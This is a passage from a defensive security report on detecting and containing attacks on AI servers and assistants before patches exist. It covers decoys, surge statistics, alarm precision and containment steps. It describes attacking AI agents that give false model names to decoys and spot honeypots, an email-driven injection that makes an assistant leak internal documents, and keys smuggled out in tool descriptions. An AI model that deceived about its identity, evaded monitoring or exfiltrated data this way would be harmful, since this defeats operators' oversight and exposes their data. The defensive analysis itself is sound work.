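The score also depends on the amount of history. After only ten emails, a step the assistant had never taken would score 3.8, so a newly installed assistant gives weak signals.

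A high score means an event is rare, but not necessarily malicious. When staff start using a new tool, its first calls score as high as an attack. AI software changes often, so there may be too many of these false alarms to handle. Attacks can also score low. If an attacker uses an email to make the assistant search internal documents and draft a reply containing what it finds, every step in the sequence is normal. Only the arguments of the calls, such as the reply's recipient or the documents the assistant opened, could reveal the attack.

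A baseline calculated from past records has another weakness, because an attacker may already have been present when the operator collected them. The attacks on Windows that Bilge and Dumitras measured often ran for months, so a company that calculated its baseline from the previous month's records could have treated the attacker's activity as normal. A written rule avoids this problem and is practical for a server with only a few jobs.

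### What a MONAI Label server could have recorded

MONAI Label is such a server. Help Net Security describes the steps of the September attack. Each step would have left traces in a particular kind of record. No account of the attack describes the university's logs, so the last two columns are inferences from those steps.

| Step in the attack | Record | How abnormal it would look |
|---|---|---|
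| The agents map the program's interface | Web requests | Somewhat: many requests in a few minutes from an unfamiliar address, but scanners also do this |
| They upload a file whose name leads out of the upload folder | Web requests, if the log includes filenames | Very: annotators have no reason to send such a name |
| The server saves the file outside its proper folder | Files written | Very |
| In a later session, they plant a file that Python runs whenever it starts | Files written | Very, unless someone is installing software |
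| They start a model-training job | Training jobs | Hardly at all, except that no annotator asked for it |
| The server starts a new Python process | Processes | Not at all: training normally does this |
| The process connects to the attackers and takes commands from them | Connections and processes | Very: a training job has no reason to give an outsider a command line |

The first strong signs would have appeared about 11 minutes after the agents began mapping the interface, when the server saved their files in the wrong place. The agents didn't take control until a later session, so an alarm between the two sessions could have prevented the takeover. The published accounts don't give the length of that interval.

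A rule that the server may write only to its data folders, and never to the folders from which Python loads code, would have raised the alarm without a learned baseline or any knowledge of the flaw. The malicious LiteLLM version of October also hid its code in files that Python runs at startup, but the rule would have been less useful there because those files arrived during an installation, when new files in Python's folders are normal.

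Records of credential use would have helped little, because the login was off by default and the attackers didn't need anyone's credentials to get in. The program also runs its own models and pays no outside provider, so there was no bill to watch. Once the process connected to the attackers, they had full control of the machine and could have altered any record on it.

### Sensors that catch attacks on ordinary software

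Intelligence teams at large companies have found that attackers knew of several unpublished flaws. The best-documented cases concern ordinary software: network equipment, an administration tool and a database engine.

Amazon's MadPot decoys recorded attacks on the Citrix flaw, later known as Citrix Bleed 2, before it was public. The flaw was in NetScaler, equipment that manages access to a company's applications. According to AWS, analysts following the same attacker then found an unusual piece of data aimed at an undocumented part of Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls who may join a company's network, and passed it to Cisco. The data exploited a flaw that let attackers run code without logging in, and attackers were using that flaw before it had a CVE number. The Hacker News (2025) calls both flaws zero-days at the time of the attacks.

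AWS writes that attackers exploited the Cisco flaw before Cisco had released patches for all affected versions, and it also calls the attacks "patch-gap exploitation". If some versions already had a patch, only their users could have protected themselves.

The backdoor the attackers installed would have been hard to catch with the records described above, because it ran entirely in memory, left few traces on disk, and had a name that resembled one of Cisco's own components. The decoys may therefore have caught an attack that many victims' own monitoring would have missed. They could catch it because the attackers were trying these flaws indiscriminately across the internet.

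Moses reports four days' warning for PHP2Shell, counted from the date in the decoys' records. Analysts may have recognised the attack later than that.

### Identifying the agents behind an attack

AI agents can reveal more than conventional attack tools. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to Moses, agents running ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security, included working memory from attack campaigns in their requests to MadPot's decoys. This memory may show what the agents have tried elsewhere, which defenders would not learn from an attack on a single machine.

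In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that make agents reveal their model and their harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. One decoy offers keys and passwords for a set of substations. To get them, the agent must name its model, justify each request in writing, and wait while the decoy holds a connection open.

Agents often give a false name, usually that of a retired model. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 introduced itself under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings. But false names follow a pattern, so the researchers discard a list of common ones and take the first plausible name that remains. This identified the right model in 89% of runs. When an agent never gives a usable name, the researchers compare its written justifications with samples from known models by how often each group of two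 to five characters appears. The harness leaves different traces, such as how long it waits before giving up on a slow command. Some harnesses also shorten any password they see before passing it to the model, so the agent sends the shortened version back to the decoy.

Together, the two methods for identifying models picked the right one of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Fixed rules picked the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became unreliable but the writing still gave useful evidence. The attacks in these tests were simulated, and real attackers may rewrite their agents' text or use a model that the researchers have no samples of.

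A fingerprint identifies the attacker's software, not the flaw. It could help with unknown flaws by linking a strange request on one decoy to a campaign analysts already know from another. But many attackers use the same popular models, so a match justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the same person is behind both.

### Attacks that Google found in preparation

Intelligence can also reveal a flaw before anyone has used it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives more detail on the criminals' plan for a mass attack. One of the exploits Google's analysts examined in connection with the plan was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems over the web. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. The script exploited an exception that the tool's developer had written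 into the code to trust certain requests.

Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. It also found mistakes in the criminals' work that probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The attack might have failed, or at least started late, even if Google had not intervened.

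In the SQLite case of 2025, Google had much less evidence. Its analysts had only traces of the attackers' preparations, which they passed to the colleagues who ran Big Sleep, a spokesperson told The Record (*Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, explains in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack was close. SQLite's developers released the fix in late June 2025, SecurityWeek reports, and Google announced the discovery in mid-July.

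This combination is promising for unknown flaws because a clue too vague for a detection rule may still narrow a search. It is hard to know how often it would work. Google declined to tell The Record what the clues were or who the attackers were, so outsiders can't check how close the attack was or whether it had already begun. If Google is right that nobody had yet used the flaw, it was never a zero-day in the strict sense, and the same applies to the flaw in the administration tool.

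For AI software, the nearest equivalent is Amazon's discovery of the Cairn panel, which came after the break-in.

### Attacks that leave few visible signs

The credential collector that InferD caught would have returned what it stole inside a normal reply. When LiteLLM tests a connection to a tool, it asks the tool for a list of its functions, each with a short description. The collector would have posed as such a tool and put the stolen keys into a description, which LiteLLM would have shown to whoever requested the test. The attackers would not have needed a separate connection to send the data out, so an operator who watched only for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have missed the theft.

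Other records could still have revealed the theft, since LiteLLM would have started a Python program that read the settings of unrelated processes. To catch the theft in the reply, the operator would have to inspect what the server sends back and flag, for example, a description that contains something that looks like a key. But if the operator saves the replies, attackers may be able to steal credentials from the logs. LiteLLM's makers believe the attackers in October took the engineers' access tokens from the logs of the company's internal server. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes puts a user's GitHub token into its output, and a LiteLLM server that logs full replies will store the token with them. An operator who inspects replies should therefore remove any credentials from them before saving them.

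Targeted attacks may never reach a decoy. The operator of the Cairn campaign gave the agents a list of university addresses, and neither InferD nor Ollure imitates MONAI Label, so neither was likely to record attacks on that flaw. Broad campaigns can also miss a particular decoy. About 65% of the addresses that contacted Ollure reached only one of its four copies, and 8% reached all four, although one attacker can use many addresses.

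Skilled attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. Hammouchi and Lenzini suspect that the most capable agents would recognise InferD and leave, which may be one reason it recorded no long sessions of tool calls. The absence of attacks on a decoy is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using an unpublished flaw, especially if the attackers are careful and have few targets.

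Customers of a hosted assistant can't monitor its processes, files and connections, which are on the provider's machines. They see only the records that the provider chooses to share. They can still log what the assistant requests from their own databases, check where their keys are in use and monitor their bills. They can also place a honeytoken, such as a fake key, in a document that the assistant can read, so that an attacker who gets the document and tries the key sets off an alarm. None of this would reveal a theft of conversations that exist only on the provider's servers. The provider is much better able to notice such a theft, because it can compare activity across all its customers and spot a strange request that appears in many accounts at once.

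## Whether early signals are reliable enough to act on

Sensors and logs can pick up an attack on an unpublished flaw, but someone has to decide whether an alarm justifies blocking traffic, waking an engineer or switching off a server. That decision depends on how often such alarms are right and how much harm acting on a false one would do. The main evidence on how often they are right comes from two GreyNoise studies of surges in attacker activity, which cover equipment at the edge of company networks but not AI software.

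### What GreyNoise counted

GreyNoise tags the traffic that reaches its sensors, for example as an attempt to use a particular old flaw. Its first study (GreyNoise, 2025) picked out unusual spikes in the tags for edge equipment and flaws rated at least 6 out of 10 for severity, then checked when the next CVE for the same technology appeared. Its second study (GreyNoise, 2026) tracked 276 tags and looked for later CVEs from the vendor whose products the attackers had targeted.

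| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From September 2024 | 14 December 2025 to 27 March 2026 (103 days) |
| Surges | 216 | 104 |
| Vendors | 8 | 18 |
| Surges with a new CVE within three weeks | 50% | About half |
| Surges with a new CVE within six weeks | 80% | 65% (68 surges) |
| Different CVEs that followed | Fewer than 30 | 33 |

Most of the 2025 spikes were attempts to exploit old flaws, some dating from 2017, that few companies would still have. In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's head of data science, suggested that attackers use these attempts to find out who runs a Fortinet or Ivanti device. Security teams ignore attacks on flaws they patched long ago, so the attacker can build a list of targets without drawing attention and have it ready for a new exploit. Rudis called this a hypothesis, and GreyNoise claimed only a correlation.

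The 80% applies to a selected group of products. GreyNoise dropped D-Link, Linksys and others because attackers probe them constantly or because they have too many CVEs for any pattern to stand out. That was reasonable because a product with a new CVE every week would have one soon after every spike. But Rudis told CyberWire that the remaining vendors "bubbled up from the signal analysis". If GreyNoise kept products partly because their spikes came before CVEs, the 80% is too high and may not hold for other products, or even for the same ones in another year. Even within the group, the signals for Citrix and MikroTik were poor, and Rudis would not have acted on them.

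The 2026 study covered more vendors and a fixed period, and its six-week figure was lower. In one of its cases, according to GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops*, eight surges of activity against Cisco products came before the disclosure of a critical Cisco flaw, the earliest by 39 days. In another, the warning for a Fortinet flaw came one day before disclosure. Cybersecurity Dive described the Cisco surges as exploitation of the flaw itself, but GreyNoise's summary supports only the weaker claim that attackers were targeting Cisco equipment in general.

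GreyNoise puts the study's median lead time at 11 days, but CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability*, based on research GreyNoise shared before release, puts it at nine. GreyNoise has not explained the difference. CyberScoop's figure may well cover only the surges that a CVE followed within three weeks, since the article gives it right after the three-week result. GreyNoise reports that, of the 68 surges that a CVE followed, 49% (about 33) preceded it by 10 days or less and 78% (about 53) by 21 days or less. The median for all 68 is therefore just over 10 days, which fits the figure of 11, while the median for the 53 is 10 days or less, which fits the figure of nine. A late revision of the data could also explain the difference.

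### How often a CVE would follow by chance

Large vendors publish new flaws so often that a CVE will frequently follow a surge even if the two are unrelated. If disclosures arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per week, the chance of at least one within t weeks is:

> chance = 1 − e^(−r × t)

Here r should count dates and not CVEs, because a bulletin with ten flaws is still one event.

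| Disclosure dates a year | Chance of one within three weeks | Chance of one within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% |
| 4 | 21% | 37% |
| 8 | 37% | 60% |
| 14 | 55% | 80% |
| 26 | 78% | 95% |

A vendor with about 14 disclosure dates a year would therefore produce GreyNoise's 80% by chance alone. At that rate, chance would also give a three-week figure of 55%, close to the 50% GreyNoise found. If spikes were early signs of a coming disclosure, one would expect the CVEs to bunch in the first weeks after them, but the two published percentages show no such bunching. This doesn't prove that the 2025 pattern was chance, because the products may have had far fewer than 14 disclosure dates a year. But the 80% means little without knowing how many there were, and GreyNoise's published summaries of the study don't compare it with chance.

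For the 2026 study, GreyNoise did compare its results with chance. The share of surges with a CVE within three weeks was 36% higher than chance would produce, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. If the 36% is a ratio, which is the more natural reading, chance would account for about 37% of the surges, or 39 of 104, against the 53 that GreyNoise observed. If the company meant percentage points, chance would account for only about 15%, and the signal would be much stronger. GreyNoise writes in its summary that statistical testing ruled out coincidence, but it does not name the test.

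The test matters because surges come in clusters. If all 104 surges were independent, chance would produce 14 extra hits less than 1% of the time. But the 68 successful surges preceded only 33 CVEs, and eight of them came before the same Cisco flaw. With half as many independent events, the probability rises to a few percent, which makes the evidence suggestive but not overwhelming. The 2025 data are even more clustered, with about six successful surges for every CVE.

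At six weeks, the advantage over chance nearly disappears. If a CVE follows a surge by chance 37% of the time within three weeks, it does so up to about 60% of the time within six, compared with the 65% observed. The observed figure may be slightly low, because GreyNoise published on 20 April, less than six weeks after the surges of mid and late March, and CVEs may have followed some of those surges later.

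Any remaining excess could also have another explanation. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, points out in SC Media's *Spikes in hacker activity seen six weeks before a new CVE* that one flaw in a product often leads researchers to look for more. A first disclosure could therefore cause both a surge of attacks on the old flaw and, some weeks later, a second disclosure. The surge would come before the new CVE even if no attacker knew about the new flaw. Ellis still found the six-week window plausible. To separate the two explanations, GreyNoise would have to compare surges with quiet periods that came equally soon after an earlier disclosure.

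As AI finds more flaws, it is also becoming more likely that a new disclosure will follow a surge in attacks by coincidence. Microsoft fixed 1,260 flaws in November 2026, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday November 2026* (2026). Because Microsoft publishes fixes monthly, a new disclosure is certain to follow any surge against its products within six weeks.

### What an operator could do with a surge

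Andrew Morris, GreyNoise's founder, told CyberScoop that the pattern is "like clockwork". But in its report, as SC Media noted, the company asks readers to treat the findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic".

The report's numbers support the caution. It recorded 104 surges across 18 vendors in 103 days, an average of about one every 18 days per vendor. An operator who stayed on alert for three weeks after each surge could spend much of the year on alert for a single vendor.

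Some surges may deserve more attention than others. GreyNoise found that the number of sessions was a better predictor than the number of addresses, and that the warning was strongest when both jumped together. Surges from many sources came an average of 21.3 days before disclosure, compared with 7.5 days for surges from a few hosting companies. The type of activity seems to matter less. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a disclosure followed 57% of the 42 scanning surges and 42% of the 12 surges of attempts to run code remotely. The second group is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

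No independent team appears to have published a repeat of either study, although Rudis invited others to try it on their own logs. No one has published a surge study of AI software either. Nishawn Smagh, GreyNoise's director of intelligence, has written that attackers are already probing the ports of language-model servers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *GreyNoise Report Warns AI Models May Lag Behind Emerging Cyber Threats*. The probing shows that attackers are interested in these servers, but not whether disclosures follow.

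The closest independent study, *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023), addresses a different question, with more convincing results. The researchers recorded traffic to 5 million cloud addresses over two years, then searched it for attacks on flaws published in that time. They found attacks on 63 flaws, about 10% of which had been attacked before publication. Whenever a detection rule matched traffic from before the rule existed, they read the traffic by hand. Some rules had matched any visit to a certain part of a program, including password guessing, so the researchers dropped the flaws concerned. No one has published a comparable check of GreyNoise's surges, so nobody can say how many involved the flaw that was later disclosed.

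### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. It depends on the share of sessions that are attacks (b), the share of attacks the detector catches (d), and the share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake (f).

> precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions in a month, of which 20 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It therefore raises 18 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.18% of its alarms are real. At five minutes an alarm, analysts would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

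People who overlook how rare attacks are expect a much larger share of alarms to be real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. In the example, if a detector caught all 20 attacks but raised just as many false alarms, only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 18 but flagged only two harmless sessions in a million, nearly half would be.

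The same arithmetic applies to published warnings. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure with 12 serious flaws or advisories that had led to no reported harm. Including the harmless cases makes the study much more informative than a list of successes. The US National Vulnerability Database had an entry relevant to 11 of the attacks, but also to 11 of the 12 harmless cases, so an entry there is almost no help in predicting an attack. Reports from major security firms did better, covering 42 attacks and four harmless cases, so 91% of the cases they covered were attacks.

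That 91% precision comes from a collection in which attacks outnumber harmless cases by more than four to one. Emeksiz and colleagues warn that it would not hold in daily use. By the formula, if only one case in 100 were a real attack, the same reports would have a precision of about 2%. The 42 also include attacks whose reports came out only afterwards.

Decoys largely avoid the problem because they have no real users. On 24 September 2026 one of GreyNoise's sensors received an attack on an unpublished flaw in Citrix NetScaler. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that the company's rules labelled the attack malicious from its behaviour within seconds, more than three days before public disclosure. Citrix was one of the vendors whose surges had given poor warning in 2025, so detecting an attack directly can work where predicting a disclosure does not. An analyst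 still couldn't tell from the label alone that the flaw was new, since most malicious requests to such sensors exploit old flaws.

### Whether AI agents make this harder

On a real server, the detector has to distinguish attacks from legitimate use. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined why detectors that learn what is normal had seldom succeeded outside research. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, but an attack on an unknown flaw resembles none of them. Errors have serious consequences, and ordinary traffic varies so much that harmless anomalies are common. A detector can also flag activity as unusual without showing the operator whether it is dangerous, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the "semantic gap".

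AI agents probably widen that gap, because an agent given the same task twice may take different steps. For example, suppose two assistants each handle 2,000 tasks a day and suffer one attack a month. The first only sorts mail, and takes a step it has never taken before in one harmless task in 1,000. The second writes and runs code, and takes a new step in one harmless task in 20. An alarm on every new step would produce about 60 false alarms a month for the mail assistant and 3,000 for the coding assistant. These numbers are invented, but in general an unusual step is weaker evidence of an attack when an agent has more freedom.

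Evidence from decoys supports the same conclusion. The trivial questions asked at Christmas 2025 and the sums sent to Ollure in 2026 are clearly probes when sent to a decoy, but on a company's assistant they could be ordinary use. Attackers' agents vary too, and a rule that looks for a known name would miss the changing false names that Pasquini and colleagues recorded in 2026.

The failed injection attempts against Claude Code's auto mode in 2026 are more encouraging, but they show only how few attacks the software missed. To work out precision, an operator would also need to know how often it stops harmless actions and how rare attacks are in normal use.

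Varied behaviour weakens a rule about results much less, because such a rule applies whichever route an agent takes. The rule against MONAI Label writing to Python's folders is an example. Stanford lecture notes that draw on Sommer and Paxson's paper similarly recommend narrowing the system's scope, using machine learning to find which features matter, and then building simpler detectors from those features.

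Combining signals also makes alarms more reliable. Suppose the AI service with 10 million sessions raises an alarm only if a session both writes a file in a forbidden place and connects to an unknown address. If each check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent, the pair catches about 16 attacks and raises about 10 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.18% with one check to about 62% with both. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a software update can trigger both checks at once.

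### When to act on a weak signal

Low precision doesn't make an alarm worthless. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given the alarm. Let C be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and D the damage that a response avoids when there is one, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. Acting pays on average if the expected saving exceeds the expected waste:

> p × D > (1 − p) × C

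Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

> act if p > C / (C + D)

The figures in this example are again invented.

| Response | C | D | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the visitor log in again | $1 | $20,000 | 0.005% |
| Move the server behind the company's private network for a day | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Replace every key the server holds | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Shut the assistant down for an eight-hour working day | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% |

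An alarm with a precision of 0.18% justifies requiring an extra login, but none of the other responses. Over the month, 10,000 needless logins would cost $10,000, while stopping 18 attacks would save $360,000. The combined alarm's precision of 62% is high enough to justify even the shutdown.

Responses that someone can quickly undo need less evidence because a mistake costs less. The shutdown costs $2,500 an hour. If an engineer can clear a false alarm and restore the assistant in 15 minutes, C falls to $625 and the threshold drops from 29% to 1.2%. Replacing keys offers no such saving, because the work is already done by the time the alarm turns out to be false. Acting quickly also matters because D shrinks while an intruder is copying keys. This is the main argument for automated responses that people can reverse.

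An organisation can also wait for more evidence before acting. Responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma and proposes policies based on a waiting time. Waiting suits slow intrusions better than a theft that takes seconds, like the one on Amazon's decoy.

After a GreyNoise surge, the probability that the vendor will disclose a flaw within three weeks is about one half, according to the 2026 study. The probability p that someone will attack a given company through that flaw before disclosure is much smaller. Suppose that one disclosed flaw in 100 has been used in secret, and that the attackers reach one exposed company in ten. Then p is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.05%, compared with about 0.04% in an ordinary three-week period. A surge might also make secret use more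 likely, which would raise p further, but GreyNoise hasn't measured that.

A surge should change an operator's decision only if the threshold lies between those two values. If a step is already worthwhile at 0.04%, the operator should take it permanently. Keeping a model server off the open internet is usually such a step. Surges are more useful for deciding when to take steps that are too expensive to keep up all year. For example, Rudis told CyberWire that even the largest companies can't afford to record all network traffic across all their devices.

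They can also help with planning for disclosure, for which the relevant probability is one half. Having an engineer ready to install a patch costs little and may save days once the advisory appears. Most of the uses that SC Media lists from GreyNoise's report are similarly modest: watching more closely when the intervals between surges shrink, considering preparing for a patch when the numbers of sessions and addresses jump together, and restricting access to an interface when a few sources concentrate on it.

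### A test for AI software

Surges could be more informative for AI software than for firewalls. A program with one disclosure date a year has only an 11% chance of a disclosure in any six-week period, so a CVE soon after a surge would be hard to attribute to chance. But such programs are also the least likely to have decoys that imitate them, and attackers with a list of targets may cause no surge. In the MONAI Label case, the agents began mapping the program only 11 minutes before they used the flaw.

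Researchers could test whether early signals are reliable by running decoys of each of perhaps 20 products for a year or more, including Ollama, LiteLLM, Langflow and some obscure ones like MONAI Label. Before starting, they would publish the list of products, the definition of a surge and the length of the window, so that nobody could later drop the products that didn't fit. They would post every surge publicly the day they saw it, including those that came to nothing.

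The researchers could estimate the chance baseline by moving each product's surges together by a random number of weeks, counting how many then fall shortly before a disclosure, and repeating this thousands of times. This keeps the clusters of surges and the real disclosure dates intact. They could address Ellis's explanation by comparing surges with quiet weeks that came equally soon after an earlier disclosure. If the true rates were 51% and 37%, as they may be for edge equipment, they would need about 95 independent surges for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if surges cluster.

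They would also have to keep every request in full. After each disclosure, they could search the stored traffic for attacks on that flaw and check the matches by hand, as Pauley and colleagues did. Public catalogues can't replace this step. Only 875 of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected came from first-hand observations recorded in a catalogue, and in their first measurement 40% of the dates were actually the day someone published an exploit. The requests that Elzer and colleagues released could be used for a trial run, but they cover only one product over two six-week windows.

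If surges beat the baseline of randomly moved dates and the stored traffic contains early attacks on the same flaws, operators of AI software would have a real warning and could use the measured precision and lead time to set their thresholds. If surges beat the baseline but the early attacks are missing, surges are useful for scheduling patches but provide little evidence about intruders. If surges do no better than the baseline, the money for watching them would be better spent on decoys and logs that can detect an attack directly.

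## Whether damage can be contained when no patch exists

An operator who decides to act on an alarm still has no patch to install, and may wait a long time for one. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 22 November, a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Organisations then need time to install patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a Verizon report in which the mean time to resolve a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

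Containment can protect an organisation for much of the time before a patch exists, because some of its steps work without any knowledge of the flaw. For example, if outsiders can't reach a server, they can't attack it directly, whatever the flaw is. But containment can't bring back data or keys that attackers have already copied, so its benefit depends on how quickly the operator acts and what the attackers could reach before then.

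### What to do, and in what order

Containment can begin with fast, crude steps and move on to slower, more thorough ones. Most of these steps take away something people were using, so an organisation has to decide in advance who may authorise each one.

| When | Step | What it stops | What it breaks | Who must be able to order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Cut network access | New attacks, remote commands and outgoing stolen data | The service, for everyone who reaches it over the network | The engineer on duty |
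| First minutes | Switch off the affected feature or tool | Attacks through that feature | Work that depends on it | The engineer on duty, with the service owner's standing permission |
| First hour | Revoke credentials | Further use of stolen keys and open sessions | Every program that shares a key | The owners of the systems that accept the keys |
| First hour | Filter the request pattern | Attacks that resemble the one observed | Harmless requests that match the filter | Whoever runs the firewall or gateway |
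| First hour | Reduce the agent's powers | Harmful actions by a model that an attacker is steering | Tasks that need the removed tools | The assistant's owner |
| First day | Keep evidence | The loss of traces that show what the attackers did | Little, but it delays the rebuild | The head of the response team |
| First day | Check stored memory | Planted instructions that would steer later answers | What the agent has learned, if the owner restores an old copy | The assistant's owner |
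| Wait for a fix | Rebuild from a clean copy | Backdoors and altered files | The service, for hours or days | The service owner |

The network cut must block outgoing connections too, because malicious code already on a server can contact the attacker. Isolating the machine is usually better than turning it off, because a shutdown erases working memory, which may hold the only trace of a backdoor.

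Switching off one feature disrupts service much less than cutting off the whole system, if the operator can tell which feature is under attack. When attackers exploited two of LiteLLM's connection-testing functions in June, operators who couldn't upgrade could block them and keep the gateway running. Help Net Security adds that they should also restrict network access and replace the stored credentials. These extra precautions mattered because the login alone would not have protected an operator. LiteLLM's makers had said that an attacker needed a valid key, but researchers at Horizon3.ai found that a second flaw, in a web library LiteLLM uses, removed that requirement.

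The operator should replace keys only after the attackers have lost access to the server, or the attackers will collect the new ones. The operator must also look for accounts and keys that the attackers created. These steps can badly disrupt service for customers. The web host DreamHost discovered on 23 October 2026 that intruders had been exploiting a flaw in its file manager since about 15 August. It took the file manager offline, ended sessions and reset passwords, and services were not back until 27 October, according to Jolyen in *DreamHost Confirms Customer Credentials Stolen in Months-Long Cyberattack*. DreamHost runs ordinary web hosting, but a company that runs many programs through one AI gateway could face a similar disruption.

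A filter that blocks requests resembling an attack is sometimes called a virtual patch. *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, from Fastly, which sells these filters, recommends giving each rule an owner and a review date, because a forgotten temporary rule may later block harmless traffic or create false confidence. Attackers can get past a filter by changing what it looks for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports Microsoft's finding that attackers using ARTEX, the AI attack framework, can vary their addresses and the software name they send with requests. A filter should therefore match something the attack requires, such as a filename that leads out of its folder.

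Reducing an agent's powers means removing its tools for sending messages, making payments, deleting data or running code, while leaving it able to search and draft. An attacker may still distort the agent's answers, but a person now has to carry out any harmful action.

A rebuilt server still contains the flaw, so it has to go back behind the same barriers until a fix arrives. Sometimes no fix ever comes. In November 2026 CISA gave US agencies until the 27th to deal with an exploited flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an old security component for websites that its developers had abandoned years before. The only lasting remedy was to replace the component, according to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026). That means changing and testing each affected website, which is hard to do within days.

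### What has to exist before the attack

The early steps are quick only if someone has prepared them. An inventory should list each model server and connector, its owner, the systems it can reach and the keys it holds. Without the last two items, an engineer can disconnect the server but won't know which passwords to replace. The UK's NCSC puts this kind of record-keeping first in an eight-point plan for resisting attacks by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

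Off switches need testing, because a switch may disable more than its label indicates or require a restart at a bad moment. The people who will use them also need permission in advance. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organisations to name authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Preapproval means staff don't have to find an executive in the middle of the night, and the service owner has to consider the disruption before anyone is under pressure.

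Short-lived credentials help less at the start of a theft than after the attackers lose access to the server. Research by the security firm Elastic, cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If a thief took a one-hour access token at a random moment in its life and first used it exactly eight minutes later, the token would already have expired in only 8/60 of cases, or about 13%. But once the attackers lose the server and can't collect fresh tokens, the old ones stop working within the hour, even if nobody remembers that they exist.

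Replacing old credentials can also limit attacks through flaws that nobody has found yet. In January 2026, after attackers broke into some customers' device-management servers, Ivanti advised those customers to change their credentials. In May it reported attacks through a different flaw in the same product, which attackers could exploit only with an administrator's login. Customers who had followed the January advice faced a much smaller risk, according to The Hacker News' *Ivanti EPMM CVE-2026-6973 RCE Under Active Exploitation Grants Admin-Level Access* (2026).

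Separated networks and minimal permissions limit how far an attacker can go before anyone reacts. CISA advises giving internet-facing systems access only to the internal resources they need. AI agents' permissions have to be reviewed regularly because agents accumulate privileges, a risk identified in guidance from CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies that Darktrace's *security after signatures* summarises. An assistant that gains one connector a month, each for a good reason, may have a combination of powers after a year that nobody would have approved at the start.

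Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, recommends removing whatever people don't strictly need, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism" in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Every plugin, open port and long-lived key would need a justification. This is good advice for forgotten systems, but it is harder to follow when the feature under review is the reason people use the product.

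### Containment on a MONAI Label server

CISA's deadline for MONAI Label was more feasible than the one for Idunno.AntiCsrf because federal agencies had a fixed release to install, which came out the day before CISA listed the flaw. But anyone who acted on the maintainers' advisory as soon as it appeared went four days without a fixed package.

During those four days, the first step was to block untrusted networks. The Hacker News specified firewall and routing rules, since a hard-to-guess address gives little protection. Annotators working from home would have lost access unless they could use a private connection. A research group could probably accept that for a few days, and the head of the laboratory could have authorised the block in advance.

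The maintainers advised switching on the login and running the program under a restricted account. These steps require more care because an operator would normally restart the server to apply them. The September attackers had planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so restarting an affected server would have run their code, just as the training job did. Switching off model training would have removed the attackers' trigger but not the file.

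The safe order is to block incoming and outgoing network traffic, copy the logs and disk, look for changed files, and only then restart. Mynavi News reports that the maintainers asked operators of exposed older versions to check for suspicious file changes before resuming service. If they find any, rebuilding the server is safer than deleting the files one by one, because an attacker with full control could have hidden others. Operators should also replace any passwords stored on the server, such as one for a medical image archive.

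The network block would have been the most effective of these measures against the September attack, because the agents came in from outside. A restricted account might have stopped them from writing to Python's folders, or at least from gaining full control of the machine.

### How separate networks helped DIVD

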